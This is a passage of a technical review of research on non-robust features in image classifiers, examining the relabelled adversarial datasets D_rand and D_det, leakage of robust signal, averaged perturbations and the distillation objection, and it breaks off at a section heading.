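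Andrew Ilyas wrote on Reddit that the result suggests the student relied more on non-robust features, but he did not claim that they matter more in general. That caution seems right, since in one of Nakkiran's runs with ordinary PGD, the student predicted the shifted label more often than the correct one.

The robust-teacher results also help to rule out the possibility that relabelling perturbed images produces clean accuracy regardless of what the perturbation contains. If it did, the D_det student should have done well with either teacher.

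### Whether 25.2% measures leakage

The robust teacher's D_rand student scored 25.2%, which is 15.2 points above chance and close to the 13.5 points that Goh's linear classifier scored. This result is better treated as a rough ceiling on leakage than as a second estimate of it, and it is a ceiling only if a standard teacher puts less of its perturbation into robust directions than a robust teacher does. In that case, the original D_rand contains less leaked signal than the robust teacher's version. The leaked signal alone should then take a student at most 15.2 points above chance, which is 29% of the original student's accuracy above chance.

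The example with $r$ and $n$ suggests that the assumption is plausible. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) provides some experimental support. It studied single perturbations that push many different pictures towards the same class. As perturbations made with a standard network were scaled up, standard networks responded more and more strongly, but a robust network did not respond at any scale. If the perturbations had contained much robust signal, amplifying it should have had an effect on the robust network. Perturbations made for one picture at a time may differ.

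Estimating an accuracy from the amount of leaked signal is harder. The 25.2% is the student's accuracy at the end of training, and Ilyas and colleagues report that students with a robust teacher became less accurate as training went on. The students probably learned the weak shared pattern early, then memorised individual pictures to fit the labels that this pattern could not explain. The leaked signal must have supported a higher accuracy earlier in training, so the ceiling should be higher too.

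Many of the attacks on the robust teacher also fail. On 70.9% of test pictures, it withstands even an attacker who will accept any wrong class, and forcing one particular class is harder. Failed attacks can still leak robust features. In the cat and dog example of Engstrom and colleagues, the attack never turned a dog into a cat, yet the fitted rule sorted every clean picture correctly. But the failures do mean that most pictures in the robust teacher's D_rand have a label that the teacher would not give them. If Wallace is right that students learn from the teacher's answers, this mismatch alone could make the dataset poor training data. The low score could therefore reflect the loss of non-robust signal, the loss of agreement between teacher and labels, or both.

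The leaked signal is probably very faint. Crawford and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and checked whether four other networks trained the same way also responded differently to the altered images. Their responses changed substantially only when the attacker could change each pixel value by about 32/255. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 norm of about 7, fourteen times the limit in D_rand. Even with D_rand's smaller limit, the student reached 25.2% accuracy.

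Park and colleagues also ran a version of Goh's test with a robust deep network's features, but on universal perturbations instead of D_rand. Their images came from ten groups of ImageNet classes and had random target labels. A network trained from scratch reached 26.5% accuracy on clean images, and a linear classifier on the robust network's features reached 22.3%. They conclude that leakage occurs but cannot account for all the signal.

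The two figures are not quite comparable, because the ready-made features come from a network that had learned from correct labels, which gives the linear classifier an advantage. With the features of a standard network, it reached 36.9%. Measured above chance, the robust features recovered a little under half of that accuracy. This is a larger share than Goh found, but universal perturbations support much less learning than ordinary ones, so a small leak makes up a larger share of it.

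With ordinary perturbations, the same team found that doubling the size limit from 3 to 6 lowered the accuracy of a random-target student only slightly, from 76.6% to 74.5%. A larger limit lets PGD shift robust features more, so one would expect accuracy to rise if leakage were its main source. The result is therefore modest evidence that leakage is not the main source.

### The gap between D_rand and D_det

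The 19.6-point gap between the standard teacher's two students limits how much leakage can have added, but misleading robust features also contribute to it. Let $N$ be the accuracy that a student would reach if robust features neither helped nor misled it. On D_rand, leakage adds some amount $L$. On D_det, the misleading robust features take away some amount $M$. If the students are otherwise comparable,

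$$63.3=N+L,\qquad 43.7=N-M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L+M=19.6 .$$

The gap gives only the sum of $M$ and $L$, but the shifted-label test suggests that $M$ is not small. The D_det student predicted the shifted class on 16.2% of clean pictures, about 11 points more often than a typical wrong class. If misleading robust features caused this excess, and the student would otherwise have classified all those pictures correctly, then $M$ is about 11 and $L$ about 8. This split is a guess. $M$ would be smaller if the student would have got some of those pictures wrong anyway. It could also be larger, because robust features that fit the new labels well may have kept the student from learning the non-robust ones thoroughly, which would not produce more shifted answers.

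Differences in training also contribute to the gap. Park and colleagues report that their students overfitted relabelled data when trained without augmentation, and Ilyas and colleagues trained their D_det student without it.

Repeat experiments are another reason not to equate the gap with leakage. Crawford and colleagues found a gap nine points wider than the original, entirely because their D_det student did worse, and leakage can't help a student trained on D_det. Springer and colleagues found gaps of 24.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.9 on small pictures of animals. The gap between the robust teacher's two students was 19.4 points, nearly the same as for the standard teacher, although one of the robust teacher's students scored below chance.

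Studies that use only random targets cannot set an upper limit in this way. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports 59.2% accuracy on a collection of tissue images where guessing would give 11%. The team had adversarially trained a network for each of its five collections, so it could have made a robust-teacher version of each dataset, which would have given some idea of how much accuracy leaked signal can produce on medical images.

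### Contaminated features

Goh's other comment describes two ways to construct a useful, non-robust feature from linear features. The first is to combine many non-robust features that each correlate weakly with the class. For example, a hundred uncorrelated features, each with a usefulness of 0.05, combine into one with a usefulness of 0.5. Goh considers this method closest to what Ilyas and colleagues have in mind. The second is to mix a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one, producing a contaminated feature.

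The features $r$ and $n$ from the earlier example can illustrate this. Let there be two classes, let $r$ have a usefulness of 0.8, and let $n$ now have none. If the two are uncorrelated, the blend

$$f=\frac{r+n}{\sqrt2}$$

has a usefulness of 0.57. The worst perturbation of length 0.5 lowers this by 0.71, to $-0.14$, almost entirely by way of $n$. So $f$ meets the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. If real non-robust features were like this, the relabelled datasets would tell us little about patterns that people cannot see.

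The same example shows how Engstrom and colleagues use D_det to rule such features out. Suppose the new label is always the wrong one of the two classes. PGD pushes $n$ towards the new label and hardly moves $r$, so the correlation with the new label is about $+1$ for $n$ and about $-0.79$ for $r$. A student that weighs them separately gives $n$ a positive weight and $r$ a negative one. On clean pictures, $n$ is noise and the negative weight on $r$ favours the wrong class, so the student does worse than chance. Its accuracy should be low on true labels and high on shifted ones. This happened with the robust teacher, while the opposite happened with the standard one.

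This argument works only if the student can separate $r$ from $n$. The blend $f$ has a correlation of about $+0.14$ with the new labels, so a student that could use $f$ only as a whole would give it a positive weight and do well on clean pictures because of $r$. The non-robust counterparts in Nakkiran's objection to the definition raise the same problem. PGD could reverse such a counterpart, and a student that learned it from D_det would classify clean pictures correctly, because the counterpart agrees with the robust feature on them.

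A student may not have to blend $n$ with $r$ as the teacher does. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 represents robust features well enough without this blend. Since $n$ does not predict the class of natural images, it is also hard to see why a newly initialized student would tie it to $r$ in the same way. Something both networks share, such as their architecture, would have to create the tie.

The robust-only test pictures of Springer and colleagues provide a partial check. If the fixed-target student's clean accuracy came from robust patterns inside contaminated features, the student should keep much of that accuracy on these pictures, whose only intended signal is robust. It kept between 9% and 36% of its accuracy above chance, while an ordinary network kept between 55% and 83%. Contaminated features therefore do not look like the main source of the student's accuracy. They may still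 contribute something, because robust patterns that the student had learned to associate with the wrong class could also have lowered its score.

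## Patterns that people can recognise in adversarial perturbations

The usual examples of leaked robust signal, such as a cat's outline or a bluer sky, are also patterns that people recognise. Robustness depends on a feature's strength relative to a limit on perturbation size, while recognisability depends on human vision, but many papers treat "robust" and "meaningful to people" as nearly the same property. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, for instance, describes non-robust features as patterns that people cannot interpret. If people can recognise some non-robust patterns, a student might learn those patterns from relabelled data. Results on D_det could then answer Goh's objection without showing that the student learned anything unrecognisable to people.

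### Robust but unrecognisable, and the reverse

A robust feature that means nothing to a person is easy to construct. One example uses a fixed pattern of random plus and minus signs, one for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, scaled to a length of 3. Adding the pattern to every cat picture and subtracting it from every dog picture changes each number by about 14 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so a person sees some grain but could hardly tell the pattern from its negative. If natural pictures vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 along this direction, the feature has a usefulness of 0.99, which falls to 0.82 under the worst perturbation of length 0.5.

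Real robust networks also seem to use cues that people do not. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for pictures that two adversarially trained classifiers confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

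The chance-level figures are less damning than they look, because the two classifiers always disagree and their agreement with people must therefore average 50%. The finding is that none of the four agreed with people more than the others did. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in the search agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore have a good deal in common with human vision, but they don't match it fully. The pictures also lie outside the small neighbourhoods of natural images where adversarial training has its effect, so the experiment does not isolate any particular robust feature.

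Robust features may overlap even less with human-perceptible patterns in other kinds of data. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), the two do not match there as they often do in image classification.

Park and colleagues give an example of the reverse case, a recognisable pattern that is not robust. One of the universal perturbations that a robust network ignored at every scale contains the faint head of a bird. The head is recognisable only in a weak sense, because nobody would notice it in the perturbed picture, only in an enlarged display of the perturbation.

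### Averaging perturbations over 270 networks

An ordinary perturbation looks like noise even when enlarged. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suggested that this is because a network's gradient is noisy and each network has learned only some of the patterns that identify an object. If the noise differs from network to network, averaging perturbations of the same picture from many networks should cancel the noise and combine the partial patterns.

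They took 200 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes and attacked each with 270 downloaded networks. For each network they made ten copies of the picture with a little random noise added, which gave 2,700 perturbations to average:

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}V_i\left(x+N_{ij}\right),$$

where $V_i$ is the perturbation from network $i$, $N_{ij}$ is the noise, $m=270$ and $n=10$. The main attacks were untargeted, meaning that they pushed the picture away from its true class without aiming for another.

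The averages looked like the original objects in negative. A perturbation of a shark picture, for example, showed the shark's contour with its sign reversed, so adding it lowered the shark's contrast. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. They flipped the sign, rescaled the perturbations for display and asked people to pick the original class from the list of 20. Twelve participants judged each quarter of the pictures, and average accuracy was 80.7%, against 5% for guessing. This test used the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD.

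The other comparisons used networks that had not contributed to the averages in place of people. The table also covers two more gradient-based attacks, CW and DeepFool.

| Attack | ImageNet, one network | ImageNet, averaged | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5.5% | 56.0% | 9% | 63% |
| CW | 4.5% | 38.0% | 10% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% | 10% | 21% |

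The test networks recognised nothing in perturbations from a single network, scoring about as well as guessing would (5% on the ImageNet pictures and 10% on CIFAR-10). This is weak evidence that the perturbations contained nothing to recognise, because the test networks had trained on photographs rather than on perturbations alone.

The human result also deserves some caution. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended heavily on which answers people could choose from, and fell to near chance under tighter controls. The 20 classes in the averaging experiment included a lemon, a pizza, an ambulance and a great white shark, which people may be able to tell apart from a rough outline. Still, 80.7% is much too high to be the result of guessing. Subtle perturbations can also influence people who see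 them as part of a picture, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

Networks respond to the averaged perturbations. At the same size, a BIM perturbation from one network lowered other networks' accuracy from about 82% to 63.3%, and an averaged one lowered it to 13.2%. Most of the effect came from the area inside the object's outline. Accuracy fell to between 32% and 37% when averaged perturbations were confined to that area, but only to between 61% and 69% when they were confined to the background, even though the background was larger. However, Menn and colleagues count everything inside the outline as human-identifiable, including any texture that people cannot recognise.

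The 80.7% figure comes from untargeted attacks only. The relabelled datasets use targeted attacks, for which the evidence is weaker. In targeted attacks, the averaged perturbations added traits of the target class, which Menn and colleagues call the generation effect. A Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. Menn and colleagues chose these pairs of similar animals because different networks make much the same changes to them. For a dissimilar pair such as car and snake, the changes differ between networks and tend to cancel when averaged. Many of the random targets in D_rand produce dissimilar pairs, such as a truck with the target "frog".

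Masking could nonetheless contribute to the accuracy on D_rand. An attack on a cat picture may weaken the cat-like patterns as well as add traces of the target. If it weakens them in the nine out of ten cat pictures that get another label, and leaves them alone or strengthens them in the tenth, those patterns end up slightly correlated with the label "cat". This is Goh's leakage, produced by weakening patterns instead of adding them. On D_det, slightly weakened cat-like patterns still predict the label "deer", so masking cannot explain the success there, and only added traces of a deer could help.

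Menn and colleagues propose human-identifiable features as a partial explanation of why students learn from relabelled data, but they did not train a student to check it. Their attack results show that already trained networks react to these patterns, but not that a new network would learn them. A student sees thousands of perturbations for each label, but this may not have the same effect as averaging them. The objects are in different places in different pictures, and a single teacher made all the perturbations, so that teacher's quirks need not cancel. One could test the explanation by keeping only the part of each perturbation inside the object's outline, or only the part outside it, and training a student on each version.

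### Universal perturbations

Park and colleagues came closer to such a test because they trained students on perturbations with visible shapes. They ran PGD on the average loss over a large batch to find one perturbation that works on many pictures. Averaging makes the perturbation less likely to rely on patterns that work on only one picture.

When enlarged, the results contain dog and cat heads, birds, outlines of cars and trucks, an insect and mushrooms. Park and colleagues tested random patches of a perturbation separately and found that the patches that looked most like the target fooled the network most often. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or upwards, as expected if they contain pictures of objects, whereas ordinary perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

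One might expect a student to learn more from these patterns than from apparent noise. It learned much less. With random targets and perturbations of the same size, the clean test accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of ImageNet classes | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Park and colleagues then varied how many pictures shared a perturbation. On the ImageNet groups, accuracy fell from 74.5% with one picture to 57.1% with two, 34.3% with 16 and 21.8% with 32. Recognisable shapes became obvious only with about 64 pictures or more. Most of the useful signal was therefore lost before the shapes became obvious, so fainter versions of these shapes probably don't account for most of what students learn from ordinary perturbations.

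The low accuracy may also partly reflect how easy the shortcut is, rather than how little the pattern has in common with real birds. If every picture labelled "bird" contains nearly the same pattern, a student can fit the labels by detecting that exact pattern, without learning anything that would help it with real birds. Park and colleagues tried more distinct perturbations and found only a marginal gain, but this check is not decisive because different universal perturbations for one target look much alike.

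Students learned something from the universal perturbations beyond leaked robust signal. With fixed targets, where leakage cannot help, a student still reached 19.1% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 26.5% for random targets under the same kind of size limit. The visible bird and dog heads may not explain this result, because the student could also learn from the parts of the perturbation that people can't recognise.

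### Robust features made of non-robust pieces

The entanglement that Springer and colleagues describe would explain why a pattern can look meaningless and still be part of something people recognise. They distinguish non-robust features that respond to small pieces of an object from those that respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to the object.

A small calculation shows how a robust whole can consist of non-robust pieces. Suppose 16 details distinguish a dog's face from a cat's, each with its own pixel direction at right angles to the others. Each detail has a strength of 0.2, positive for dogs and negative for cats. A perturbation of length 0.5 can push any one detail from 0.2 to $-0.3$, so every detail is non-robust. The whole face is the sum of the details, divided by $\sqrt{16}$ to give its direction a length of 1. Its strength is

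$$\frac{16\times0.2}{\sqrt{16}}=0.8,$$

and the worst perturbation of length 0.5 still leaves 0.3. The face is robust.

If PGD uses its whole budget on one detail, the detail moves 0.5 towards the target and the face moves $0.5/4=0.125$. On D_rand, both become correlated with the new labels. The student's accuracy counts as evidence for non-robust features if it learns the detail, but the same perturbation counts as leakage if it learns the face.

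An experiment that tried to measure leakage by removing the leaked signal from D_rand and retraining the student could give different answers depending on how it removed the signal. If we undo the change in the detail, the change in the face disappears too, which leaves nothing to attribute to leakage. If we instead undo the change along the direction of the face, about 94% of the change in the detail remains, and any accuracy the student loses would count as leakage.

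Features divide cleanly into robust and non-robust only when no strong feature is built from weak ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) meets this condition with a toy model that compresses and reconstructs 100 independent inputs. Thirty inputs had a large amplitude and served as robust features, and seventy had a small amplitude and served as non-robust ones, whereas the features of photographs are not sorted in advance. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly those seventy inputs in every setting.

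Results from Crawford and colleagues suggest entanglement in real images. They trained an ordinary network on pictures rebuilt from a robust network's features, and it reached 84.5% accuracy on clean pictures, close to the adversarially trained network's 87.8%. Under a weak attack that could change each pixel value by at most 3/255, its accuracy fell to 42.2%, while the adversarially trained network's was still 83.2%.

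They then repeated the procedure, using the new network's features to rebuild the pictures. People can see the class named by the label in the first set of rebuilt pictures, but in the second set they mostly see the unrelated pictures from which the procedure started, as they do when it uses a standard network. This is a judgement by eye, but it fits the loss of robustness. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset does not determine which features a network will use, because robust features contain useful non-robust ones and ordinary training can use those instead.

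The boundary between robust and non-robust patterns also depends on the limit on perturbation size. Springer and colleagues found that a standard network correctly classified 58.3% of test pictures rebuilt from another standard network's features. The figure rose to 79.9% when the features came from a network trained to withstand perturbations of length 1/16, and fell to 56.3% at length 1. The patterns that networks share most thus seem to be slightly robust. Some may survive a perturbation of length 1/16 but not one of 0.5, the limit used for D_rand, and so count as non-robust under that limit.

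Entanglement is less of a problem for D_det, because the detail and the face have opposite signs there. In the example, suppose every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat "dog". After PGD reverses one detail, that detail points to the new label with a strength of 0.3, while the whole face still points away from it with a strength of 0.675. A student that does well on clean pictures must have relied on the detail. The 43.7% accuracy on D_det therefore remains good evidence of learning from features that are non-robust under the chosen limit. But the detail is still part of a dog's face, and the accuracy alone doesn't show whether a person would recognise it.

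## Learning from a model's mistakes on unaltered images

The patterns that a student learns from relabelled pictures may have come from its teacher, whether or not people could recognise them. Wallace tested this distillation objection on unaltered photographs.

### Training on another network's errors

Wallace trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the training set). It classified 62.5% of the training images and 63.1% of the test images correctly. Wallace then replaced every training label with the network's prediction and discarded the images it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered images, all wrongly labelled. A new ResNet-18 with random initial weights, trained on these images for 50 epochs, classified 49.7% of the clean test images correctly.

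Stopping the teacher early was probably necessary, because a fully trained network fits nearly all its training labels and leaves few errors to learn from. The student recovered about three quarters of the teacher's accuracy above chance (39.7 points out of 53.1) from little more than a third of the pictures. Wallace does not report how often the two networks gave the same wrong answer on test pictures. This would have been useful because a close copy should repeat many of its teacher's specific mistakes.

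Another experiment used pictures from a different task. MNIST is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothes, shoes and bags. Wallace trained a small network on MNIST to 99.1% accuracy, ran it on the Fashion-MNIST training pictures and recorded the digit it chose for each. It labelled one dress an "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly. When Wallace rescaled the clothing pictures to match MNIST's average brightness and contrast, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

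The remaining experiment did use adversarial perturbations, but on two-dimensional points instead of photographs. Wallace scattered 32 points at random in a square with sides of length 1, gave each a random label from two classes, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. Wallace then moved points by at most 0.12 in each coordinate, to places where the network gave the opposite answer, and labelled them with that answer. A new network trained on the moved points gave the correct label for 23 of the original 32.

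Random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. The new network might even be expected to do worse than guessing, because the moved version of a point lies close to the original and has the opposite label. The original labels were random, so no pattern in the square could predict them for new points. The new network can only have recovered them from the old network, which had memorised them.

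This is the clearest case of copying among the three, but copying is easy in two dimensions. A point in such a square is about 0.09 from its nearest neighbour on average, so a shift of 0.12 can move it farther than that distance. The moved points therefore cover the square densely enough to trace much of the old network's boundary. CIFAR-10 pictures, by contrast, have 3,072 dimensions, and a perturbation of length 0.5 is small compared with the distance between two typical photographs.

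### From errors to distillation

Wallace argues from these experiments that training on the relabelled datasets is a case of distillation. On this view, both kinds of dataset pair images with a trained network's predictions, and a student network can learn some of the trained network's features from these pairs, whether or not the images are perturbed.

The experiments support the claim that wrong labels can carry information about a network. The student learned about digits from pictures of clothes, and the labels seem to be the only possible source of that information.

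The conclusion that perturbations are unnecessary applies to learning from wrong labels in general, but not to D_rand and D_det. Without the perturbations, a student should score about 10% after training on D_rand and close to zero after training on D_det.

### Green frogs and green horses

Engstrom and colleagues suggest how a student might learn from a teacher's errors on ordinary photographs. A moderately accurate teacher might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A student trained on such errors would also learn to associate green with frogs, which helps on the test set.

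Some made-up numbers show how this can work even when every label is wrong. Suppose that 80% of frogs and 20% of horses appear against green, and that the teacher calls every green picture a frog and every other picture a horse. With 100 pictures of each animal, we get:

| Pictures | Number | Teacher's answer | Kept as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green frogs | 80 | Frog | No |
| Other frogs | 20 | Horse | Yes |
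| Green horses | 20 | Frog | Yes |
| Other horses | 80 | Horse | No |

The student trains on the 40 errors. Two rules fit them perfectly. One is that green pictures are frogs, and the other is that animals shaped like horses are frogs (and animals shaped like frogs are horses). On clean test pictures with the same proportions, a student that has learned the colour rule scores 80%, the same as its teacher, while one that has learned the shape rule scores 0%.

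The training data doesn't favour either rule, so the outcome depends on which signal the network learns more readily. If a student uses both signals, they agree on every training picture but conflict on 80% of test pictures, where its answer depends on which signal it weights more heavily.

D_det sets up the same kind of contest between the visible cat and the perturbation towards "deer", which the perturbation mostly won.

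D_det is probably the harder dataset for a student to learn the right cues from, because the true class determines the new label and the misleading rule therefore works on every training picture. In Wallace's CIFAR-10 data, the teacher may have mistaken one cat for a dog and another for a frog. Recognising a cat rules out the label "cat" and makes some other labels more likely, but the student needs the cues that the teacher used to determine which one is right. However, PGD can make the helpful signal in D_det much stronger than it naturally is, which should make it easier to learn.

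The frog example also shows why Wallace's data is limited as evidence about non-robust features. A green background is easy for people to see, and is probably robust too. A network trained for only two epochs may well rely mostly on coarse cues like this. The 49.7% accuracy could therefore come from robust features, non-robust features or both. Unlike D_det, the dataset isn't built so that the two kinds of feature indicate different classes.

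### Information in the labels and information in the images

The two kinds of dataset carry information about the teacher differently, which weakens the analogy between them. In Wallace's data the teacher supplies the labels for unaltered photographs, whereas in D_rand and D_det the teacher does not choose the labels, and all the information about it is in the altered pixels.

The contrast is a little less sharp than this, because Wallace's teacher also determined which photographs to keep. In the frog example, a fixed rule would produce the same labels, since every kept frog is labelled "horse" and every kept horse "frog". The student can learn the colour rule only because the 40 pictures are an unusual selection, in which all the horses are green and none of the frogs are. With ten classes, both the labels and the selection carry information. One could separate them by shuffling the wrong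 labels among pictures of the same true class, which would preserve the selection but remove the teacher's answer for each particular picture. Wallace does not report such a test.

The 18,768 labels together hold at most about 60,000 bits of information, because each one picks out one of nine wrong classes, which takes at most 3.2 bits. A ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so the labels can't have specified the teacher's weights. The student must have got most of its behaviour from the photographs and from its own tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others.

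Altered images can carry more information about the teacher, because PGD builds each perturbation from the teacher's gradients, and gradients reveal a lot about a network. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* by training copies of networks from their responses to chosen inputs. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the copy needed about 100 photographs when it could match the original's gradients as well as its outputs, and about 10,000 when it had only the outputs. In the simplest case, a linear score $w\cdot x$, the gradient is the template $w$, so a single gradient reveals the whole model.

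The students in the relabelled experiments have a harder task than these copies. They receive only the altered image, so they cannot subtract the original to isolate the perturbation, and they are trained to predict a label rather than match a gradient. The results of Milli and colleagues therefore show that a perturbation could contain a lot of information about the teacher, but not how much of it a student learns.

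This difference weakens Wallace's analogy but not necessarily the distillation objection. If anything, D_rand and D_det give a student more opportunity to copy its teacher than a list of wrong labels does. The difference also means that we cannot use the 49.7% to estimate how much of the 63.3% or 43.7% comes from distillation, because the students received different information in a different way.

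### The authors' reply

Engstrom and colleagues accept the experiments but dispute what they imply. They distinguish two meanings of "distillation". In weight-space distillation, the student would end up with parameters similar to the teacher's. They rule this out because their results also hold for students with other architectures. In feature-space distillation, the student learns to use the same features as the teacher, which they write is "actually precisely our hypothesis too".

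Recent work on subliminal learning illustrates a kind of copying that depends more on a model's weights. In the set-up described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a teacher and a student start from identical weights. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits, and the student then trains on random noise to match some extra teacher outputs that are not used to classify digits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a student trained on three such outputs classified more than half of the MNIST test digits correctly. Wallace's students started from fresh random weights and learned from the teacher's actual answers, so their learning did not depend on sharing the teacher's starting weights.

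Engstrom and colleagues also argue that feature distillation would fail in World 1, because a student would learn only quirks of the teacher that don't help on clean images.

The argument about World 1 holds for the results on photographs, despite the experiment with points in a square. Those points had random labels, so the data contained no useful features, yet a student learned 23 of the 32 labels from adversarial examples. But Wallace tested that student on the same points that the teacher had memorised. Neither network could have been expected to beat guessing on new points with random labels. The CIFAR-10 test pictures were new to both teacher and student, and a student can do well on new pictures only by using something that predicts their class.

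Their reply also compares distillation with ordinary training, which one could describe as distilling the people who labelled the pictures. The comparison is helpful, but it has a consequence the reply does not discuss. A network trained on human labels may learn textures that no labeller used, because those textures happen to predict the same labels. Similarly, a student of the frog teacher might learn the texture of grass instead of the colour green. The term "feature distillation" therefore assumes that the student uses the teacher's features, which accuracy alone can't establish.

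The phrase "precisely our hypothesis" is also slightly too strong for Wallace's CIFAR-10 experiment. The hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues is specifically about non-robust features, so a student model that learned to associate green with frogs would not be evidence for it.

### When consistent labels are enough

A stronger version of the objection would be that a student can recover a teacher from any large set of inputs that the teacher has labelled consistently. The success on D_rand and D_det would then be little evidence of what the perturbations contain. Engstrom and colleagues give two arguments against this. They also cite a dataset by Nakkiran whose labels match the teacher's answers, but students trained on it fail to learn the true classes.

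One argument uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is $d+1$ for linear classifiers with $d$ inputs and a threshold. For large neural networks it exceeds the number of training pictures, so many different networks can agree with the teacher on every training picture and disagree elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that $d+1$ consistently labelled points are enough to recover a linear classifier but may not be enough to recover a deep network.

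The statement about linear classifiers is correct if each point comes with the classifier's numerical score, which gives $d+1$ equations for $d+1$ unknowns. It fails with labels alone, even for a classifier that compares a single number with a threshold, because two labelled points show only that the threshold lies between them.

More labels do solve the problem for linear classifiers, even when the inputs are meaningless. Let a teacher answer $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w\cdot x$, and let each input $x$ be Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every pixel. Multiplying each noise picture by the teacher's answer and averaging gives

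$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot x)\,x\right]=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

Every noise picture correlates very slightly with the template $w$, positively or negatively, and the teacher's answer gives the sign. If the pictures are multiplied by these signs and averaged, the rest of the noise tends to cancel out. With 60,000 pictures of 784 pixels, the size of MNIST, the average would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the template. The student would recover the teacher's feature even though it would not be visible in any single picture. In this simple case the template is also the teacher's full set of weights, so feature-space and weight-space distillation are the same.

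Deep networks have no such formula. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that Milli and colleagues could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on Gaussian noise. The clearest figures in that work are for a smaller network. A copy made from that network's outputs on 10,000 noise inputs reached 71% accuracy on MNIST but only 11% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. The same number of real CIFAR-10 photographs was enough to reconstruct the network.

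Other work confirms that the inputs matter a lot on CIFAR-10. In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019), students were trained on the outputs of a teacher with 95.58% accuracy. A student reached 28.29% accuracy when the inputs were MNIST digits and 90.65% when they were photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes. The success with clothes and digits is therefore a poor guide to what consistent labels can do on harder tasks.

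Distillation also depends on whether the inputs cover all the teacher's classes. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) trained students on a teacher's full probabilities for unrelated inputs. A CIFAR-10 student reached 14.4% accuracy with random noise, and 31.3% when they selected the noise so that the teacher assigned roughly equal numbers of inputs to each class. On MNIST, the same change raised accuracy from 81.6% to 92.9%. D_rand and D_det have this balance by construction, which may make them good for distillation regardless of which features PGD changes.

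The failure with Gaussian noise is also less fundamental than it looked in 2019. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal activations using averages stored during training. Noise produces very different activations, so the stored averages no longer fit. Raikwar and Mishra (2022), in *Discovering and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, computed the teacher's averages from the noise instead. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.5% to 86.0%, compared with 93.3% for its ResNet-34 teacher. The student was trained without photographs, although it used averages computed from the test images when classifying them.

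This result weakens the argument that cites Milli and colleagues, since a deep network's outputs on noise can be enough for a student to learn most of what the network learned. But these students received full probabilities and a continual supply of fresh noise, whereas the students trained on D_rand and D_det got one label per picture and a fixed set of 50,000 pictures. The VC-dimension argument still shows that consistent labels need not determine a large network, but not that students will usually fail to recover one.

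### A disagreement about facts or about description

Most of the disagreement is about how to describe the results. Engstrom and colleagues dispute none of the numbers, and they call the experiments a "creative demonstration" that networks can learn from data that look meaningless to people. Wallace claims only that students "somewhat" recover the original model's features, which is much weaker than the claim the VC-dimension argument is meant to refute.

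Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function from images to numbers, which makes it hard to distinguish distilling a teacher from learning non-robust features. The difference between the teacher's scores for "cat" and "dog" is a feature under this definition. It is useful because it predicts the class of natural images, and non-robust because PGD can reverse its sign with a small perturbation. A student that copied this difference perfectly would have both distilled the teacher and learned a non-robust feature.

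It is still unclear how much of what the student learns is particular to its teacher. One test could compare the student's errors on clean test pictures with those of its teacher and those of an independently trained network of the same accuracy. The student's errors should resemble both networks' about equally if it learned patterns that any good network would find in CIFAR-10, but it should share noticeably more errors with its teacher if it learned much that was peculiar to that teacher.

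## Students whose architecture or starting weights differ from the teacher's

Engstrom and colleagues dismiss weight-space distillation because their results hold for students with other architectures. A student with different layers from a ResNet-50 cannot end up with the same weights, because the ResNet-50's weights have no counterparts in it. The strength of this argument depends on how well students with other architectures learn, and on whether copying between networks normally requires shared weights.

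### Five architectures and one teacher

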